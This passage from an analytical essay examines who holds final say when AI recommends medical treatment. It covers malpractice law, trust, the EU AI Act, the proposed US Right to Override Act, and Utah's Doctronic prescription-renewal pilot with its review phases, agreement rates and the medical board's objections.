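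When a program meets these conditions, Berz would expect a doctor who departs from its advice to explain why. Evidence that the program did badly with similar patients could justify the departure, but unease alone would not. Following an endorsed program would normally count as reasonable, unless the doctor ignored its known limits. Berz also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a hospital or developer that fails to keep or disclose records it controls, so that defendants don't benefit from opacity.

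One of Berz's arguments is weaker. A program that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor on trial, so she would require evidence that it was better in that doctor's hands and for that patient. But as she explains, English law generally holds doctors to a common standard, whatever their ability. Being worse than average is therefore no defence, and few doctors have treated enough similar patients to prove that they are better than average. Requiring the program to explain itself also offers less protection than it seems to, because explanations can make wrong recommendations more convincing.

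Her account allows justified overrides, so the physician who knows about the planned stop in feeding would have a good defence. But it gives no defence to a physician who rejects an endorsed program's dose and can't say why.

### Trusting a physician and relying on a machine

Even if the law always ensured that someone compensated the patient, care by algorithm might still lack trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that patients can rely on a program but can't trust it. In his example, Stan, a burglar, relies on Jane to leave her house at nine every Monday, as she always does. Brendan, who is chronically ill, counts on his family doctor of 15 years to relieve his pain. Both men confidently predict what someone will do, but only Brendan trusts that person.

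Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. Annette Baier holds that trust depends on the other person's goodwill, not merely on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, people trust someone only if they believe that person takes their interests into account because the interests are theirs. On another view, trusting someone means believing that they *ought* to do something, not just that they will. A program has no goodwill, and nobody can sensibly accuse it of breaking an obligation. Hatherley concludes that if programs replace physicians as the authority on diagnosis and treatment, relationships in medicine will become shallower.

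He thinks trust matters both in itself, because illness leaves patients vulnerable, and for its effects. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal embarrassing facts and to keep taking their medicine. A program that chose slightly better treatments could do worse overall if patients stopped telling anyone about their symptoms. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether this would happen, since a definition of trust can't settle it.

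A binding recommendation limits how a physician can act on her concern for her patient, though it does not lessen that concern. If she knew that a dose was wrong for him and had to give it anyway, he could still trust her to tell him the truth but not to protect him. However, if the program chose doses that relieved his pain more often than hers did, her concern for him would be a reason to follow it.

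Hatherley deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, the kind binding recommendations most require. A patient can't trust an insulin program, but he can trust the people who chose it to have tested it honestly, to listen when a nurse reports a problem and to withdraw it if it injures people. They have obligations to him, although he will probably never meet them. Many patients will find it harder to trust a committee than a doctor they have known for 15 years, and a woman who arrives unconscious in intensive care may have had no chance to form either kind of trust.

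## Rules that protect, narrow or remove the physician's final say

Lawmakers and medical associations have begun to write rules about who has the final say. Most of them keep the physician at the second or third of the six degrees of limitation, where she sees the program's recommendation and may reject it. Utah is testing a route to the sixth degree, in which software renews prescriptions before any physician looks at the case. A few of the rules fit a different ethical argument better than the one their supporters give.

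### Europe and the professional bodies

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices containing AI, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people a hospital assigns to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures depend on the system's risks and autonomy.

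Once these duties apply, a hospital would find it hard to defend a rule that nobody may reject a recommended dose. But Article 14 doesn't require the treating physician to have the power to reject it, so the hospital could give that power to a senior colleague on call. The article also doesn't ban autonomous systems, so an insulin pump that adjusts its own rate might comply if a nurse can see what it is doing and switch it off. Non-maleficence is the best argument for requiring human oversight, because somebody should be able to stop a program that is injuring a patient. This oversight offers less protection against harms that nobody at the bedside can see, such as a bias that shows up only across thousands of patients.

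The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) lists protecting human autonomy as its first principle. It concludes that people should stay in control of medical decisions and that clinicians should be able to override AI. "Autonomy" here covers both the patient's control over her care and the physician's control over the AI, and one can exist without the other.

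The American College of Physicians held in a 2024 position paper that AI should complement, not supplant, physicians' decision-making. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, insists that physicians "have to be in the loop", but the association's August 2026 framework is more flexible. Axios reported that the association accepts that individual tasks will change with technology, while the physician's responsibilities, including clinical judgement and stewardship of AI, remain stable.

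Whyte also fears a slippery slope. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance from the Medical Establishment* quotes him asking whether AI prescribing would lead to AI ordering diagnostic tests. The worry has some basis, since Utah has already gone from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting a program diagnose acne. But each step needed a separate agreement, and the state could have refused the second.

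### The Right to Override bill

In October 2025, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997; U.S. Senate, 2025), which would protect overrides much more firmly. The bill would require employers that use AI to support clinical decisions to let health professionals override its output promptly whenever they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train these professionals in the software's limits and set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, to review its use.

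An employer could not dismiss, demote or discipline a professional, or give her worse shifts, for a permitted override. The Department of Labor could fine the employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for a repeated one, and the professional could sue. The protections also cover reviewers employed by insurers, who may fear for their jobs if they depart from a program's projection.

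The bill's definition of AI includes software based on clinical guidelines, so it would cover Morris's insulin program as well as machine learning. A hospital could still ask a physician to record her reason for declining a dose, but it could not make the dose binding. It probably also could not make her get a colleague's agreement before declining, because the bill relies on her own judgement.

The bill would require employers to have a policy against sharing data about how often a particular professional follows or overrides the software, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. It makes exceptions for telling a patient about a decision in her own care and for legal proceedings, including malpractice suits. Employers could still study how well the software performs.

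These rules would stop a manager from circulating a ranking of physicians by how often they override the algorithm. They could also make it harder to learn which overrides help patients. A large hospital could pool its physicians' records to avoid identifying individuals, but in an intensive care unit with three physicians, everyone might still guess whose overrides went wrong.

On the instrumental account, the bill's main weakness is that it makes no exception for tasks in which overrides harm patients. Even if a good trial showed that patients did worse when physicians could change the insulin dose, a hospital could not take that freedom away. The argument from responsibility supports the bill better, because the bill leaves physicians open to malpractice claims over their overrides, and a person who may have to answer for a decision should be free to make it. However, the bill would not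 reduce the legal risk that the mock-jury experiments revealed, so a physician protected from her employer could still follow bad advice for fear of a lawsuit.

The Senate referred the bill to its health committee on the day the senators introduced it. A bill at that stage binds nobody.

### How Utah planned to remove the physician

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product. It did this for Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The terms appear in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

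A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. The program also checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must send complicated cases to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

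The original list had 192 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. It also had riskier drugs, such as the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a sedative.

The agreement set out three phases:

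1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The program becomes autonomous in phase 2. A physician who spots a mistake at that stage may still be able to phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the tablets.

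### When does the physician's review end?

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors were checking an AI program's first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The same article said the program renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", and some accounts give the impression that physician review ended at once. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* gives the threshold as 250 renewals, after which the program works alone.

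The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the threshold was originally 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250, and the office must approve the move to phase 2. The separate thresholds are an improvement, because 250 prescriptions across 192 drugs would average only 1.3 per drug.

In July, KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that doctors were reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, still described a physician approving every renewal. On this latest account, the best-known example of AI prescribing without a doctor still required a doctor's approval. In practice it was close to the third degree of limitation, since physicians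 could reject any renewal and someone analysed each disagreement. The agreement's first year ended in late October 2026, and the office has to decide whether to extend it.

### What the early results show

According to Origo, the program recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It passed the other cases to a physician. Reviewers thought its caution was justified in 69 per cent of these and excessive in the rest.

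For every 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which a physician would have questioned. The program would also have held back about 87 that the reviewer thought it could have renewed. In phase 2, the 65 renewals a physician would have questioned would go to the pharmacy before anyone objected.

That may be less serious than it sounds. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update after about three months, reports no serious safety incidents and rates the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The office also admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefit.

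Agreement with physicians is also a limited measure. Reviewers who see the program's recommendation first may accept it too easily, which would inflate the 91 per cent figure. If physicians' opinions are the standard, the program can at best match them. Showing that it is better than physicians would require evidence of better outcomes, such as fewer missed doses or hospital admissions.

Utah has set stricter terms for a later pilot. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Legion Health's program must agree with clinicians in more than 98 per cent of its first 250 cases, and in 99 per cent of the next 1,000 before it moves to occasional checks. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement rate would fail the first test. Doctronic's contract lists how often physicians agree with the program as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

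Doctronic's evidence before the launch was weaker still. In the company's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 per cent. The consultations were not prescription renewals, and KSL reports that no independent reviewer had assessed the paper. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told KSL that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the program started. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but these figures fall far short of supporting that claim.

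### The licensing board's objection and the state's defence

In a letter dated 20 April (KSL places it in March), the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the program at once. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave KSL the strongest medical reason for the objection, speaking only for himself. The list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed, so an earlier prescription is poor evidence that the drug is still suitable. The chatbot asks about new illnesses, but a patient with a slowly bleeding ulcer may not know she has one, and a physician might notice that she looks pale.

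The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the program because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They also cited the program's ban on controlled substances, its monthly reports, and the AI office's power to change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. They noted that the board's role is advisory and criticized its members for writing outside a public meeting.

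The reply answers the demand for an immediate halt but hardly supports the plan. If the program is safe because physicians review every renewal, that does not show it will be safe when they stop. The state needs the results of phase 1, including what the physicians caught, to judge whether it will be.

Its better argument is about access. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is worse off than one who gets them from a competent program. This argument from beneficence depends on how many patients are in that position. Some people skip their medicine because of its price or side effects, as the legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh point out in the *New England Journal of Medicine*,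 and automatic renewal doesn't solve either problem.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, told KSL that opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Even if he is right, doctors' motives don't change the risk of giving a blood thinner to a patient with an ulcer.

The board has gained some influence since. It now has a working group that meets the AI office. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla Health, the company behind the acne program, met the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Nolla's program prescribes eight creams and gels to people who may never have used them. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' every week afterwards. (The AI office's own description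 has two physicians making the advance check.)

### Whose prescription is it?

Gerke, Cohen and Parikh doubt that the Doctronic program is legal. As Technology Networks reports, they argue that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. If the software is a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would normally have to authorize it before its release, even for a pilot. A federal statute also requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorize a refill, which Gerke takes to mean a human. The FDA has taken no action against the program. Gerke also thinks it would be dangerous to include drugs whose doses must be chosen for each patient. The program can't change a dose, but it could still wrongly renew a dose that no longer suits the patient.

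Utah answers the question about the prescriber by having every prescription go out under a licensed physician's name. From phase 2 onwards, that physician may not have seen the case before the patient gets the drug. If the law requires a person to decide, the physician's name on the form seems a poor substitute for that decision.

This arrangement also assigns responsibility strangely. Under its agreement, the state promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber when she relies on the program and has no contact with the patient. But patients can still sue, and the AI office calls the named physician the accountable practitioner behind each order. She could become a "liability sink", blamed for a decision she never made. The office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, and it bars them from broadly disclaiming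 liability. It would be more honest to name the company as the responsible party and hold the physician answerable for the protocol she approved and the cases she reviewed.

### Federal rules on software that advises or prescribes

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in the House of Representatives, would remove the statutory obstacle that Gerke describes. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe a drug if the state has authorized the system by statute and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it as a device. Utah's temporary waiver might not count as authorization by statute, and KSL reports that the FDA has not authorized any AI chatbot. The bill would not require evidence that patients do better with the system than with a physician. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to older ones, which is a much lower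 standard than the argument from beneficence requires.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, covers programs that advise health professionals. Federal law does not count such a program as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. The guidance relaxed the agency's earlier position on programs that offer a single recommendation. The agency will now tolerate them when only one option is clinically appropriate.

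This exemption is justified partly because a professional is supposed to check the software's recommendations and be free to reject them. A hospital that made those recommendations binding would remove this safeguard, so it should first have the program tested as if no physician were checking it.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that considers assessing medical devices based on generative AI somewhat as examiners assess physicians, Axios reported. Utah's officials have outlined a similar idea for the medical board, in which the FDA would evaluate training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing discipline. The residency is a more useful comparison than the exam, because a program with a perfect exam score might still fail to notice that a patient is confused, which anyone who passes the exam can be expected to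 notice. Only supervised practice would reveal that failure.

### Conditions for removing the veto

Utah's AI office gives a simple rule for choosing what to test: the worse the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the office is to allow it. That is the beginning of a conditional rule, one that ties the physician's discretion to the task. The arguments so far suggest five conditions for removing her veto:

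- The program gets better results than physicians do, in the population where the hospital or state will use it.
- Its mistakes do little harm, and somebody can reverse them.
- The right answer depends little on the patient's values.
- Somebody monitors the results and can stop the program.
- A named party accepts liability.

Prescription renewal and the choice of cancer treatment come out very differently:

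| Condition | Renewing a long-used blood pressure drug | Choosing a cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Better results locally | Unproven, but a trial could test it | Testable for survival, but not for one ranking meant to suit everyone |
| Low, reversible harm | Usually, for a short renewal | No |
| Little dependence on values | Mostly | No |
| Monitoring | Possible within months | Often takes years |
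| A named party liable | Partly, in Utah | The hospital would have to accept it |

The two tasks differ most on the condition about values, because more data will not remove that difference. A patient who asks to renew a drug has usually already chosen it with a physician, and her request is some evidence that she still wants it. A patient with a new cancer diagnosis has made no such choice, so a hospital could at most require oncologists to use the program's survival estimates, not its ranking of treatments.

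The condition about harm also applies differently to different drugs on Doctronic's list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatically renewing 10,000 prescriptions prevents 200 patients from going a week without their tablets but allows 20 renewals that a physician would rightly have stopped. Patients gain overall if an unsuitable renewal is less than ten times as harmful as a missed week. With a cholesterol drug, neither mistake is likely to do much damage. With a blood thinner, a missed week could lead to a stroke and an unsuitable renewal to a fatal bleed. Requiring a physician's approval is therefore not automatically the safer choice, because the delay can also kill. The state needs better evidence about blood thinners before it decides either way.

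The first condition may be too strict for renewals where physicians are scarce. A program that is only as safe as a physician would still improve care there, because patients could use it the same night. But if patients can easily reach a physician, the state has no reason to remove her if the program is only as safe as she is.

Monitoring is where Utah's plan looks thinnest. If a program seriously harms 1.2 per cent of patients, the chance of seeing no such harm in 250 cases is

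(1 − 0.012)²⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

So a clean record over 250 renewals can't rule out serious harm to about 1 patient in 80, and a clean record over 1,250 can't rule out harm to about 1 in 400. Doctronic could be far safer than that, but these numbers would not prove it. Reviewing 5 per cent of renewals in phase 3 would miss most rare mistakes, so the state would also have to track patients' outcomes, for example by checking hospital admissions for bleeding.

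Someone also has to decide whether a program meets the conditions. KSL reports that the five AI specialists who oversee the Doctronic program include no doctors. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, describes changing the rules about who may do what as his department's "core expertise". The office may have the legal expertise, but judging whether a renewal was dangerous takes clinical knowledge. It has since brought in outside clinicians and plans to have third parties vet new proposals.

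A rule that lifts human review under certain conditions must also be able to restore it. In Utah's pilots for acne and physical therapy, a severe adverse event sends every case back to human review. That protects patients only if enough physicians are available to take over and have kept up their skills.
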